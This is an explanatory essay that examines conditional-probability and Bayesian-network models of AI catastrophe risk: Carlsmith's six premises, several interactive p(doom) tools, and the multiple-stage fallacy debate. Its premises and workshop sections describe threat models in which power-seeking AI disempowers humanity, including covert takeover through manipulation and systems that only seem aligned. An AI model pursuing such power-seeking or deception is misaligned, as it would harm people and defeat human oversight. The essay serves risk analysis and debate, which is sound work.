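# Do interactive probability models of AI risk improve reasoning or merely formalize guesses?

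## What does a model of AI risk built from conditional probabilities compute?

In a conditional-probability model of AI risk, the user estimates how likely each step towards catastrophe is, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and a formula combines these estimates into one probability. The result is usually some version of p(doom), shorthand for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. One influential model dates from 2021, and several websites now let visitors enter their own numbers into it or similar models.

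Until September 2026, p(doom) was discussed mostly by insiders. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), backed him the same night. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

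*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists other people's estimates, which run as high as the 99.99% given by the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives 10% to 25%. Some of these people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Their deadlines also differ, when they give one.

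Hubinger gave an overall probability. GDN Online reported that he rated the risk from existing models as low and did not spell out how AI might come to wipe people out. The omission matters because most probabilities the public sees, such as rain forecasts and the odds for an operation, come from a well-understood procedure, as Valentine (2026) points out in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*. People therefore suppose that an expert's 20% does too, when the expert may only mean "unlikely but far from impossible". The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asked what a sensible estimate would look like.

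A model built from conditional probabilities is one possible answer to Harford, because it is a procedure with inputs that anyone can inspect. That does not show whether following the procedure improves the final number.

### Two formulas

The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability of B on the assumption that A has happened:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If A happens in 40 of 100 equally likely futures, and B also happens in 10 of those 40, then P(B|A) is 25%. The other 60 futures don't affect this probability.

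Multiply both sides by P(A) and the definition becomes a recipe for the probability that both things happen. Repeating the move for a longer series of events gives the chain rule:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂|A₁) × … × P(Aₙ|A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

Each factor represents a stage. The rule is exact no matter how strongly the events depend on one another, provided the user judges each stage on the assumption that all the earlier ones occurred.

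The law of total probability handles alternatives. Suppose exactly one of the scenarios S₁ to Sₙ must happen, and D is the disaster:

P(D) = P(S₁) × P(D|S₁) + … + P(Sₙ) × P(D|Sₙ)

Someone might give a 30% chance to very fast AI progress, with a 20% risk of disaster in that case, and a 70% chance to slower progress, with a 5% risk. The total risk is 6% + 3.5% = 9.5%. This is a weighted average, so it always falls between the lowest and highest risks included. When a model instead multiplies a chain of conditional probabilities, each added stage with a probability below 100% lowers the product.

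### Carlsmith's six premises

The influential 2021 model comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks one route to catastrophe into six premises, all with a deadline of 2070. The premises concern APS systems, short for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and it models the world well enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve.

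| Premise | Probability if all earlier premises hold | Probability that all premises so far hold | Probability that the chain breaks here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
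| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilization, so the term covers more than everyone dying.

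The last column divides the future into seven outcomes that cannot overlap, made up of six ways for the chain to break and one catastrophe. The essay *AI Probability Trees* describes each as a possible world. In 2021, Carlsmith assigned most of the probability of avoiding catastrophe to two of them. He gave 35% to APS systems not being feasible by 2070, and 31% to a world where such systems are feasible and there are strong reasons to build them, but safe ones are not much harder to make. Someone who now treats premise 1 as certain and keeps his other estimates gets a 7.9% probability of catastrophe.

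Users can easily enter the wrong kind of number in a chain like this. Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4 is his probability that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage in a world where tempting but unsafe systems are already easier to build than safe ones. He says that assuming premises 2 and 3 raises his estimate a lot. Without assuming the earlier premises, the probability of that damage within this argument is 13.5%, the product of his first four estimates. A user who entered 13.5% for premise 4 would count the first three premises twice and get a final probability of about 1%.

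The 5% is also a lower bound, as Carlsmith points out, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises holding. For example, systems that fall short of the APS definition might seek power, or someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases. This adjustment can be calculated using the law of total probability. If each of the six outcomes in which a premise fails still carried a 2% risk of catastrophe by some other path, together they would add 1.9 percentage points, bringing the total to about 7%. His estimate excludes scenarios in which people misuse AI to seize power.

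In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%. His note gives the new total but no new values for the premises, so a reader can't tell from it what changed. To get from 5% to 10%, he would have had to raise either premise 3 or premise 5 from 40% to about 78%, or change several premises together. Raising any one of the other four to 100% would not have been enough. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology destroys humanity's future, but gave no deadline.

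He never claimed much precision. When he used low-end and high-end values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

### From a chain to a network

A Bayesian network covers many paths at once, while a chain follows only one. The network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. These tables are enough to calculate any other probability involving those variables.

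A simple model might have three variables, here with invented numbers. Competition between AI developers is either fierce (60%) or mild (40%). Developers cut back on safety testing with a probability of 70% if competition is fierce and 20% if it is mild. A serious accident has a probability of 30% if they cut back and 5% if they don't. In the model's diagram, one arrow runs from competition to testing, and another from testing to accident.

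The probability of reduced testing is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 50%. The probability of an accident is therefore 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 17.5%. Multiplying along the worst path (fierce competition, then reduced testing, then an accident) gives only 12.6%, because it leaves out accidents in the other branches.

Unlike a simple product of stage probabilities, the network can also be used to update the probability of a cause after observing its effect. Suppose an accident happens, and nobody outside the companies knows how fierce the competition was. Under fierce competition, the probability of an accident is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 22.5%. So the probability that competition was fierce, given the accident, is 0.6 × 0.225 / 0.175, or 77%, up from 60%.

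The arrows that the modeller leaves out matter as much as the ones included. By drawing no arrow directly from competition to accident, the modeller assumes that competition affects accidents only through testing. If competition also leads companies to skimp on security, the modeller needs a third arrow and a table of four accident probabilities instead of two.

### Coherence and calibration

All of these calculations help make a person's probabilities coherent, which means consistent with one another under the rules of probability. Calibration means that probabilities match outcomes. For example, about one in ten of the events that a calibrated person gives a 10% chance will happen.

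A person's probabilities can be coherent but badly calibrated. Suppose a forecaster in a desert town gives a 90% chance of rain every day, and puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 95% if it rains today and 45% if it doesn't. These probabilities are coherent, because the law of total probability gives 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 90%, which matches the forecast for tomorrow. But if it rains on only 3 of the next 100 days, the daily 90% forecasts were far too high.

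The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The desert forecaster scores 0.79. Forecasting 50% every day would have scored 0.25, and forecasting 3% would have scored 0.03.

Setting all six of Carlsmith's premises at 99% gives a 94% chance of catastrophe, and setting them all at 10% gives a one-in-a-million chance. Both sets of answers are coherent, and a calculator will accept either.

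Coherence still has value. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set with a better Brier score whatever happens. Someone who gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain will score better by changing both to 50%. But not every coherent revision guarantees an improvement. Keeping 60% for rain and lowering the other figure to 40% is also coherent, but scores worse than the original pair if the day stays dry. Similarly, a risk calculator user whose direct estimate is 20% but whose stage probabilities multiply to 5% has found an inconsistency. Accepting the 5% would remove it, but the error may be in the stage probabilities.

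Carlsmith ran a check of this sort on his own estimates. In an appendix he compresses the argument into three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build (35%), and deployed unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The second premise has a probability of 40% in the longer version, which assumes strong incentives, while the short version does not. By the law of total probability, 35% must equal 80% × 40% + 20% × x, where x is the probability of the same premise in a world without strong incentives. This makes x 15%, which fits his remark that such systems would then be less attractive to deploy. The totals are slightly inconsistent. The short version covers every case that the long one does and some others, so it can't be less probable, but it multiplies to 4.55% and the long one to 5.14%. Both round to 5%, and Carlsmith regards differences of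 that size as noise. He found the cross-checking "at least somewhat helpful".

### Three things a model might improve

The claim that these models improve reasoning could mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

The formula may help people who hold sensible views about the stages but combine them badly in their heads. Researchers can test this without waiting until 2070 by comparing people's direct estimates of the overall risk with the results implied by their own probabilities for the stages. They also need to check that those probabilities are properly conditional and that the scenarios neither overlap nor leave gaps.

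Breaking the problem into six narrow questions might also improve the inputs, by reminding a person of evidence that one broad question would not bring to mind. But it might mislead them if the questions are confusing or leave out important routes to the outcome. Arithmetic can't settle which effect is larger. Researchers would have to test people on questions with known answers and compare the accuracy of those who broke the problem up with that of those who didn't.

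The remaining possible benefit is better disagreement, which is close to what Carlsmith said he wanted. He offered his numbers as a way of "facilitating productive disagreement", and hoped for debate about the arguments more than for agreement on a figure. Suppose a second person accepts four of his six probabilities but puts premises 3 and 5 at 90%. That person's total is 26% against his 5%, and they both know which premises to argue about. To show this benefit, a study would need to find that real opponents use a model to identify such points, and that discussing them changes someone's mind or at least helps each side understand the other better. Carlsmith saw one obstacle, which is that his premises are imprecise enough that two people who give different numbers for the same premise may be interpreting it differently.

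## Which interactive tools exist, and how do they work?

The wording of an interactive tool matters as much as its arithmetic if two people can read the same premise differently. The builder picks the events, writes the questions and decides which events can lead to which others. The user supplies the probabilities and, in a few designs, the structure as well.

The interactive versions came after diagrams with no numbers. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a fault tree (a diagram of how events combine to cause a failure) with six conditions that must all hold, but did not assign probabilities. Ten years later, in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that professional risk modellers had no consensus on the best method for AI.

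### Sliders on Carlsmith's premises

The simplest design keeps Carlsmith's chain of premises. In 2023 the psychologist Michael Noetel built a web app with sliders for the premises, initially set to Carlsmith's values, and a flow diagram showing how much probability remains after each one. The app multiplies the probabilities the user enters and restates the result in more tangible terms at the bottom.

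Noetel also shortened the premises. One commenter objected to the result and rated the tool "vastly more misleading than helpful". The fourth question was whether misaligned systems "would" do a lot of damage by seeking power, which a reader can take to be about a typical system. If there are 10,000 misaligned systems and each has a 1% chance of doing great damage, the right answer for a typical system is 1%. But the formula needs the chance that at least one of them does great damage, which is close to 100% unless they all tend to behave alike. Carlsmith's own premise is about "some" deployed systems, so the shorter wording introduced the ambiguity.

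In the same year, members of the Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project put Carlsmith's premises into Analytica, a program for building visual models. The project's earlier report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), had mapped a much wider debate, from general beliefs about AI to takeover scenarios. The Analytica model covers only Carlsmith's argument and adds two things to it.

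The software also models how far experts disagree. Open Philanthropy had asked several reviewers for their own probabilities, and the user can load any of their answers. The reviewers' median total is 9.15%. Some left some answers blank because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem. For each of the six premises, the software fits a bell curve to the reviewers' answers, on a scale that keeps every probability between 0 and 100%. It then repeatedly draws a value from each curve and multiplies the six values together. In one of the builders' examples, about 10% of the simulated experts put the risk above 17%, and about 5% put it above 27%. Anyone making a decision still needs a single probability, and the builders suggest using the mean.

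The other addition is a weight for the outside view, an estimate based on how similar claims have turned out rather than on the steps of the argument. The builders discuss five comparisons, including the record of past predictions of catastrophe, the record of long-range futurism, and the way a more capable species tends to displace others. The user rates how strongly such comparisons support the risk and how much they should count. If the premises give 5%, the outside view gives 1%, and the user trusts the premises three times as much, a weighted average is 4%. With equal weights, it is 3%.

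The user also picks a deadline, but it doesn't affect the calculation. Someone who moves it from 2070 to 2040 has to lower the sliders by hand.

### What the MTAIR workshop found

One of the builders took the model to a workshop with fellows of PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. The fellows complained mainly that single premises combine very different scenarios.

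They took premise 3, that safe systems are much harder to build, to mean that at least one misaligned system gets built somewhere. That leaves open whether careful developers have also built aligned systems, which could help defend against the misaligned ones. So a user who comes to premise 4 has to average over several kinds of world. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

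| World in which premises 1 to 3 hold | Share of those worlds | Chance of great damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned systems already help with defence | 40% | 30% |
| Earlier accidents have led to a strong response | 30% | 50% |
| Every system is misaligned and trouble builds slowly | 20% | 90% |
| A misaligned system appears too suddenly for any response | 10% | 95% |

The answer to premise 4 is then 54.5%. A user who pictures only the sudden case will enter 95%, and one who pictures only the defended world will enter 30%. Both are sensible answers to narrower questions, and the slider accepts either.

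Workshop participants also found that the trillion-dollar damage threshold in premise 4 fits some scenarios badly. An AI might take over covertly, through manipulation and economic pressure, or people might hand power to a system that only seemed aligned. Neither route requires that much damage. Someone who expects a quiet takeover and reads the premise literally must therefore enter a low probability, which lowers their overall risk estimate even if they are more worried than most. Participants also wondered whether spending on defence should count towards the trillion.

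They proposed splitting Premise 3 into two questions, one about the chance that someone builds a misaligned system and another about how hard it is to build an aligned one. They also suggested replacing "advanced capabilities" with a list of measurable skills, such as hacking or spreading propaganda, and giving the outside view as much weight as the premises, which was more than the default setting gave it. Users can't simply copy most published forecasts into the Premise 1 slider, because those forecasts are about human-level performance on benchmarks, which a system could reach without the planning and strategic awareness in Carlsmith's definition.

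### Flowcharts and maps that users build

Swante Scholz's Map of AI Futures (2024) replaces the chain with a branching flowchart. White boxes contain questions and grey boxes are intermediate states. The endings are red for existentially bad outcomes, yellow for ambiguous ones and green for good ones. Each slider sets the probability of an answer, assuming events have reached that question. The map multiplies the probabilities along each path, then adds up the results for all paths that end in the same colour. A shareable link stores all the settings.

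One user entered a set of answers and got 8.9% for extinction, 1.1% for a good outcome and 90% for something in between. The user's own estimates were about 10% for extinction, 88% for utopia and 2% for something in between. The two extinction figures are close, so a person who looked only at p(doom) would have missed the large differences in the other two outcomes.

The mismatch proves that something is inconsistent, but it doesn't show where. The user may have answered some questions carelessly. The map may lack the routes by which this person expects things to go well, which is what the user suspected. Or the map may use yellow for an ending that the user would call utopia. Clicking on any box makes it the new starting point, so the user could look for the source by working down the map and comparing its forecast from each state with their own until the 87-point gap in good outcomes appears.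 Moving the sliders until the chart shows 88% would remove the mismatch, but the user would learn nothing from it.

A newer site, the *Singularity Possibilities Map*, has about 20 questions, and the user's answers lead to one of 28 outcomes, with a story of how it unfolds. A story is easier to imagine than a chart of probabilities, but it can make a path look more likely than it is. Someone who is 70% sure of each of 20 answers, given the ones before, should give the whole sequence a probability of 0.08%.

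In all the tools above, the builder sets the questions. In *It's dangerous to calculate p(doom) alone! Take this*, a game developer presents their own tool, the Probability Calculator, which lets users create the events themselves and join them with AND, OR and NOT. Two further sliders account for anything the user forgot. "Skepticism" works like an extra requirement and "leniency" like an extra route to the outcome. For example, if two independent requirements have a 50% chance each, the chance that both hold is 25%. A hidden third requirement with an 80% chance lowers this to 20%, and a hidden alternative route with a 10% chance then raises it to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%.

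The developer calls the calculator a tool for expression, not evidence, and says its numbers are guesses "all the way down". He also reports having trouble building useful maps, because he kept wanting to fudge numbers or link two events without saying how one causes the other. The calculator doesn't support such links.

### Networks taken from a text

Other tools start from existing writing. *graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* contains an interactive diagram of numbers that Christiano, an alignment researcher, published, including a 22% chance of an AI takeover. Its author notes that some flows in the diagrams may be guesses.

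Meyer's *AMTAIR* (2025) automates this kind of work. A language model reads a text, lists its main claims and records which ones influence which. The software then generates a question for each probability the resulting Bayesian network needs, and the language model answers them, using the author's numbers where there are any and inferring the rest. A person can correct the structure before the numbers go in.

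The number of questions grows quickly as a variable gains causes. A variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight conditional probabilities, one for each combination. AMTAIR produced 23 variables, 29 arrows and more than 100 questions from Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith's chain has only six probabilities, so the language model had to infer most of the rest.

The probabilities in the extract that Meyer prints from this network are inconsistent. Existential catastrophe has a probability of 5%, and human disempowerment has a probability of 20.8%. But catastrophe follows disempowerment in 95% of cases and never happens otherwise, so its probability should be 0.95 × 20.8% = 19.8%. The error probably comes from misusing one of Carlsmith's figures, since 20.8% is the probability that his first three premises hold, while disempowerment requires all five and has a probability of 5.4%.

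Meyer's demonstration with rain, a lawn sprinkler and wet grass has a similar error. Rain has a probability of 20%, and the sprinkler runs 1% of the time when it rains and 40% when it doesn't, so it runs 32.2% of the time overall. But the output lists 44.8% for the sprinkler and 32.2% for wet grass, so the two figures seem to be swapped. Checking that each probability and its complement add up to 100% wouldn't catch either error.

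People also have trouble extracting the numbers. Two people with experience in formal logic extracted a network by hand from a paper on the dangers of near-term AI. Meyer reports that they nearly agreed on the main variables and arrows, but their figures for the same conditional probability differed by as much as 30 percentage points. The paper contained phrases such as "may intensify cyber warfare", which one reader could take as 40% and another as 70%. Each person took four to six hours, compared with under two minutes for AMTAIR. The extracted network is one interpretation of an author's beliefs, so a user who wants their own p(doom) still has to replace the numbers in the tables.

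### The AI Safety Camp map

In May 2026, nine participants in AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams work on research projects, published *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues). They wanted a structure that an optimist and a pessimist could both accept, even if the two disagreed about nearly everything, so they built the map from splits into worlds that don't overlap and together cover every possibility.

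The first split separates AI-driven worlds, where AI makes the danger more likely, from all others. If a user gives the AI-driven branch 80%, with a 20% risk of catastrophe inside it and 2% outside, the total is

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16% + 0.4% = 16.4%

The builders say they argued a good deal about how to define this branch. Its 20% also includes catastrophes not caused by AI, such as a natural pandemic that ended civilization in an AI-driven world. If disasters unrelated to AI carry the same 2% risk in both kinds of world, AI adds 0.8 × 18 = 14.4 percentage points, and the other 2 points would exist without AI.

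Three more splits divide the AI-driven worlds. The first is whether a single AI causes most of the danger or several do (the "multipolar" worlds). If it is a single AI, the second split is whether that AI has an internal model of the danger or, roughly, whether it knows what it is doing. A simple missile-detection system that a nuclear power had trusted with retaliation would have no such model. If the AI has one, the third split is whether it expects the danger it is causing, which it would not if it were making a mistake.

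The four splits lead to five endings, so a full set of answers takes nine numbers, four for the splits and five for the risks. The invented answers below fill in the 80% branch and keep its risk at 20%. In this example, half of the AI-driven worlds have a single dangerous AI, 80% of those AIs have an internal model, and half of the AIs with a model expect the danger.

| Ending | Share of all worlds | Risk of catastrophe there | Contribution to the total |
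| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI doesn't make the danger more likely | 20% | 2% | 0.4 points |
| Several AIs cause most of the danger | 40% | 15% | 6.0 points |
| A single AI without an internal model | 8% | 5% | 0.4 points |
| A single AI that expects the danger | 16% | 50% | 8.0 points |
| A single AI that doesn't expect it | 16% | 10% | 1.6 points |

Below the top level, each box on the map shows two numbers that are easy to misread. The box for a single dominant AI would show 10%, the probability that the world has a single dominant AI and a catastrophe happens. The smaller number beneath it would be 12.5%, the same probability assuming the world is AI-driven. Neither number is the risk in a world with a single dominant AI, which is 25% (10% divided by the 40% probability of such a world).

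Labels let the user rename the danger ("existential catastrophe", "everyone dies", "a bioweapon gets deployed") and change the timeframe. Other labels record whose view it is and whether it includes outside-view considerations. All of these labels change only the text, so a user who switches from 30 years to 10 will see the same total until they change the probabilities. But the labels help people who compare totals see whether they are talking about the same event and deadline.

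Users can also set the probability of a higher box directly, which overrides everything below it, and switch between that value and the calculated one. Comparing the two is a useful way to check whether the user's estimates are consistent.

### Sensitivities and cruxes

A sensitivity analysis calculates how much the final probability moves when one input changes. Let a be the probability of the AI-driven branch, q the risk inside it and r the risk outside it. The total is

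P = a × q + (1 − a) × r

The map computes the derivative of P with respect to each input. The derivative with respect to q is a, which is 0.8 in the example. The derivative with respect to r is 1 − a, or 0.2, and the derivative with respect to a is q − r, or 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. Raising q, the risk inside the AI-driven branch, by 10 percentage points therefore adds 8 points to the total, while raising a, the probability of that branch, by 10 points adds only 1.8.

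These figures are exact for a change of any size, as long as only one input changes. Raising both inputs by 10 points brings the total to 27.2%, a point more than the 26.2% from adding the separate effects (16.4 + 8 + 1.8), because the two increases multiply each other. The derivative also doesn't account for how unsure the user is about each input. An input with a sensitivity of 0.18 could matter more than one with 0.8 if the user has no idea about the first and is nearly certain about the second.

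For this reason, the map accepts ranges as well as single numbers. It can combine the extremes of the ranges or draw random values from within each range, treating the inputs as independent. It then estimates how much the uncertainty in the total would shrink if the user were more certain about one box.

The crux analysis uses the same arithmetic to compare two people. A crux is a question where agreeing would most reduce their disagreement about the final answer. For each box, the map swaps in the other person's number, keeps everything else fixed, and draws a bar showing how much the total changes. In the example from Herrington's team, person A thinks that multipolar AI carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe and person B thinks 15%. If A adopted B's figure, A's total would move 2.2 points towards B's, and if B adopted A's, B's total would move 2.4 points towards A's.

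The two bars differ because A and B give multipolar worlds different probabilities. Changing the risk in multipolar worlds by 5 points moves A's total by 2.2 points, so A must give these worlds a probability of 2.2 / 5 = 44%. For B it is 2.4 / 5 = 48%. A's 44% could come from an 80% chance of an AI-driven world and a 55% chance that such a world is multipolar. Whether the box is a crux depends on how far apart the two totals are. A 2.2-point change would close most of a 3-point gap but very little of a 40-point gap.

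Some bars point the other way. Suppose A's total is 30% and B's is 20%, but in worlds where AI doesn't raise the danger, A puts the risk at 1% and B puts it at 5%. If A gives those worlds a 20% share, adopting B's 5% raises A's total to 30.8%, further from B's total even though they now agree on one more input.

The bars also don't add up to the gap. Suppose A and B both see no risk outside the AI-driven branch. A gives the branch 50% and the risk inside it 10%, for a total of 5%. B gives them 90% and 50%, for a total of 45%. Adopting B's risk inside the branch would raise A's total by 20 points, and adopting B's branch probability would raise it by 4, which leaves 16 of the 40 points unexplained. Making the same swaps with A's numbers would lower B's total by 36 and 20 points, which add up to more than the whole gap. The bars are therefore better for ranking disagreements than for measuring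 them. In this example, both people's bars rank the risk inside the branch first.

Users can save their answers, send them as a link, or compare them with stored worldviews of well-known people. An AI inferred these worldviews from public statements, and the people haven't endorsed them. A reset button sets every box to 50%, which makes the total 50% as well.

### What users found missing

The first commenters liked the interface but thought it left out the most important questions. One wanted it to include whether AI progress would be fast or slow once it took off, whether current alignment techniques would carry over to stronger systems, and whether governments would take the risk of extinction seriously. The same person thought it almost irrelevant whether a superintelligent AI has an internal model of the catastrophe. Another also thought the tool's last two splits were irrelevant, and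 would have started with the chance of a strong treaty banning dangerous AI and the difficulty of alignment.

The builders replied that they had added the internal-model split because "AI" also covers older systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and that systems that don't understand what they are doing pose a different kind of danger. On timing, they pointed to the timeframe label, but the commenter had asked how fast AI will improve once it takes off, and a deadline doesn't settle that. They accepted the broader criticism, saying that a structure meant for everyone will have some parts that are essential to one person and meaningless to another.

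The five endings cover every case, so the missing questions don't make the total wrong, but users have to work through those questions without the tool's help. Someone might think alignment techniques have a 60% chance of succeeding, with a 5% risk of catastrophe if they do and 80% if they don't. They would have to calculate 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 80% = 35% elsewhere and enter only the result. If another user enters 5% in the same box, the crux analysis will show that the two disagree on this number but not why. The second user may expect alignment to succeed. Carlsmith's chain comes closer to capturing this reason, because it has a separate premise for how hard safe systems are to build.

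While trying to divide up the possible worlds for the map, Herrington's team noticed they had been assuming that a dangerous AI must intend harm. They hadn't thought much about powerful, otherwise aligned systems that make mistakes, and came to see that scenario as considerably more likely. People who only use the finished map may not get the same benefit.

Another member of the project thought the trees had a deeper problem than missing boxes. *are we locked into p doom* describes trees with over a dozen boxes, many of which turned out to contain questions of definition, such as whether indifference to people counts as misalignment. Until people agree on the definitions, they can learn little about the world from a probability for such a claim. The participant also objected that one version of the tree had about a dozen boxes for an AI's abilities but only two for its surroundings.

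The participant's own tool multiplies three probabilities: that dangerous conditions in the world can change, that AI is powerful enough to change them, and that they get worse faster than people can correct them. It defines doom as being on a course that society can no longer correct, even if no catastrophe has happened yet. A 10% from this tool therefore doesn't measure the same thing as a 10% from Carlsmith's chain.

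## Does multiplying the stages of an argument bias the answer downward?

Carlsmith's chain has six stages and the participant's tool has three. Even if both chains led to the same event, they could produce different answers, because people may judge six small steps differently from three large ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that breaking an outcome into stages tends to make it look too unlikely. In early 2016 he named this the multiple-stage fallacy.

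He blames three habits. First, people update too little. Each stage's probability should assume that all the earlier stages happened, but people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through it. Second, they overlook other routes to the outcome, so they treat a stage as necessary when it isn't. Third, they avoid extreme probabilities. Someone afraid of sounding overconfident won't put 97% on anything, so every extra stage lowers the total further, and a sceptic has a reason to keep adding stages.

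Multiplying moderate probabilities can produce an extreme one. A person who gives each of six stages a 50% chance sounds humble but ends up 98% sure that the outcome won't happen.

### Trump's six stages

Yudkowsky's example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six hurdles and gave Trump a 50% chance at each, for a combined chance of about 1.6%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had cleared four of the six. By Silver's method, he had a 25% chance of clearing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74%. To match the markets, the chances at the last two hurdles had to be something like 90% and 80%, which would have sounded reckless without a market to support them.

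A simple invented example illustrates the updating problem. Suppose that in August 2015 there is a 20% chance that Trump is a strong campaigner, with a 90% chance of clearing each hurdle, and an 80% chance that he is a weak one, with a 40% chance of clearing each. His chance at the first hurdle is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50%, the same as Silver's figure. But each success makes it more likely that he is strong, so his chances at the six hurdles, each assuming he cleared the earlier ones, are 50%, 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87%. They multiply to 11%, seven times Silver's result. After four successes, his chance of clearing the last two is 72%.

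The real case is weaker evidence against Silver than the contrast between 25% and 74% suggests. Bettors knew how Trump had won the early contests, and by how much. In August, Silver had to average over every way Trump might get that far, including narrow and lucky ones. If Silver's first four numbers were right, replacing the last two with the markets' 74% raises the original forecast only to 4.6%. Trump did win the nomination, but Yudkowsky picked the case after the surprise, and candidates who are given 2% and then lose rarely get written about.

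Yudkowsky also criticised a much longer breakdown that Jeff Kaufman had used to estimate the chance of success for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them). Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities assumed nothing had gone wrong earlier, and that he had left out other routes to success because every one he had heard of was much less likely. He wanted to see examples of people using the method and evidence of whether it helped them before anyone called it a fallacy.

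One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought Kaufman had probably still updated too little. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make someone more likely to develop the technology for revival. Kaufman would have had to reason this way about some 30 separate probabilities. Another comment quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used such breakdowns all the time. Those forecasters were accurate, but their accuracy may have come from their skill rather than the method.

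### Carlsmith's reviewers

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made this criticism of Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each stage will move their estimates towards 50%, so an argument with n stages will come out near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever its subject. That is 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Soares worried that Carlsmith's 5%, which lies between the two, was mostly a product of the method.

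Carlsmith's own three-premise version offers a partial test. If he had been giving every premise about 50%, cutting six premises to three would have raised the total about eightfold. It fell slightly, from 5.1% to 4.6%. But he already knew the long version's answer when he wrote the short one, so the agreement doesn't prove much.

Soares tried the same thing on himself. He gave the three premises in the short version 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He guessed that the six-premise version would come out lower, then filled it in quickly and got 69%. Part of the drop comes from the premise that safe systems are much harder to build, which he put at 95% in the short version and 90% in the long one. The two figures should have been equal, because he had given 100% to the preceding premise about incentives. The rest comes from splitting the final 95% into three premises, which he gave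 95%, 95% and 100%, for a product of 90%. The 8-point drop is consistent with a downward bias from adding stages, though Soares was rounding to the nearest 5% and expected a drop.

Other reviewers answered the same six questions, with very different results:

| Reviewer | APS systems feasible | Incentives | Safe ones much harder | Great damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Overall estimate |
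| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
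| Nate Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% | over 77% |

Most of the overall estimates are the product of the six answers, so we can't tell from them what these people would have said without the chain. But Kokotajlo, who also worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, gave an overall estimate 21 points above his product. Part of the gap may come from routes to catastrophe outside the six premises, and part from a feeling that his stage probabilities were too low, but the two numbers alone aren't enough to tell how much each reason contributed.

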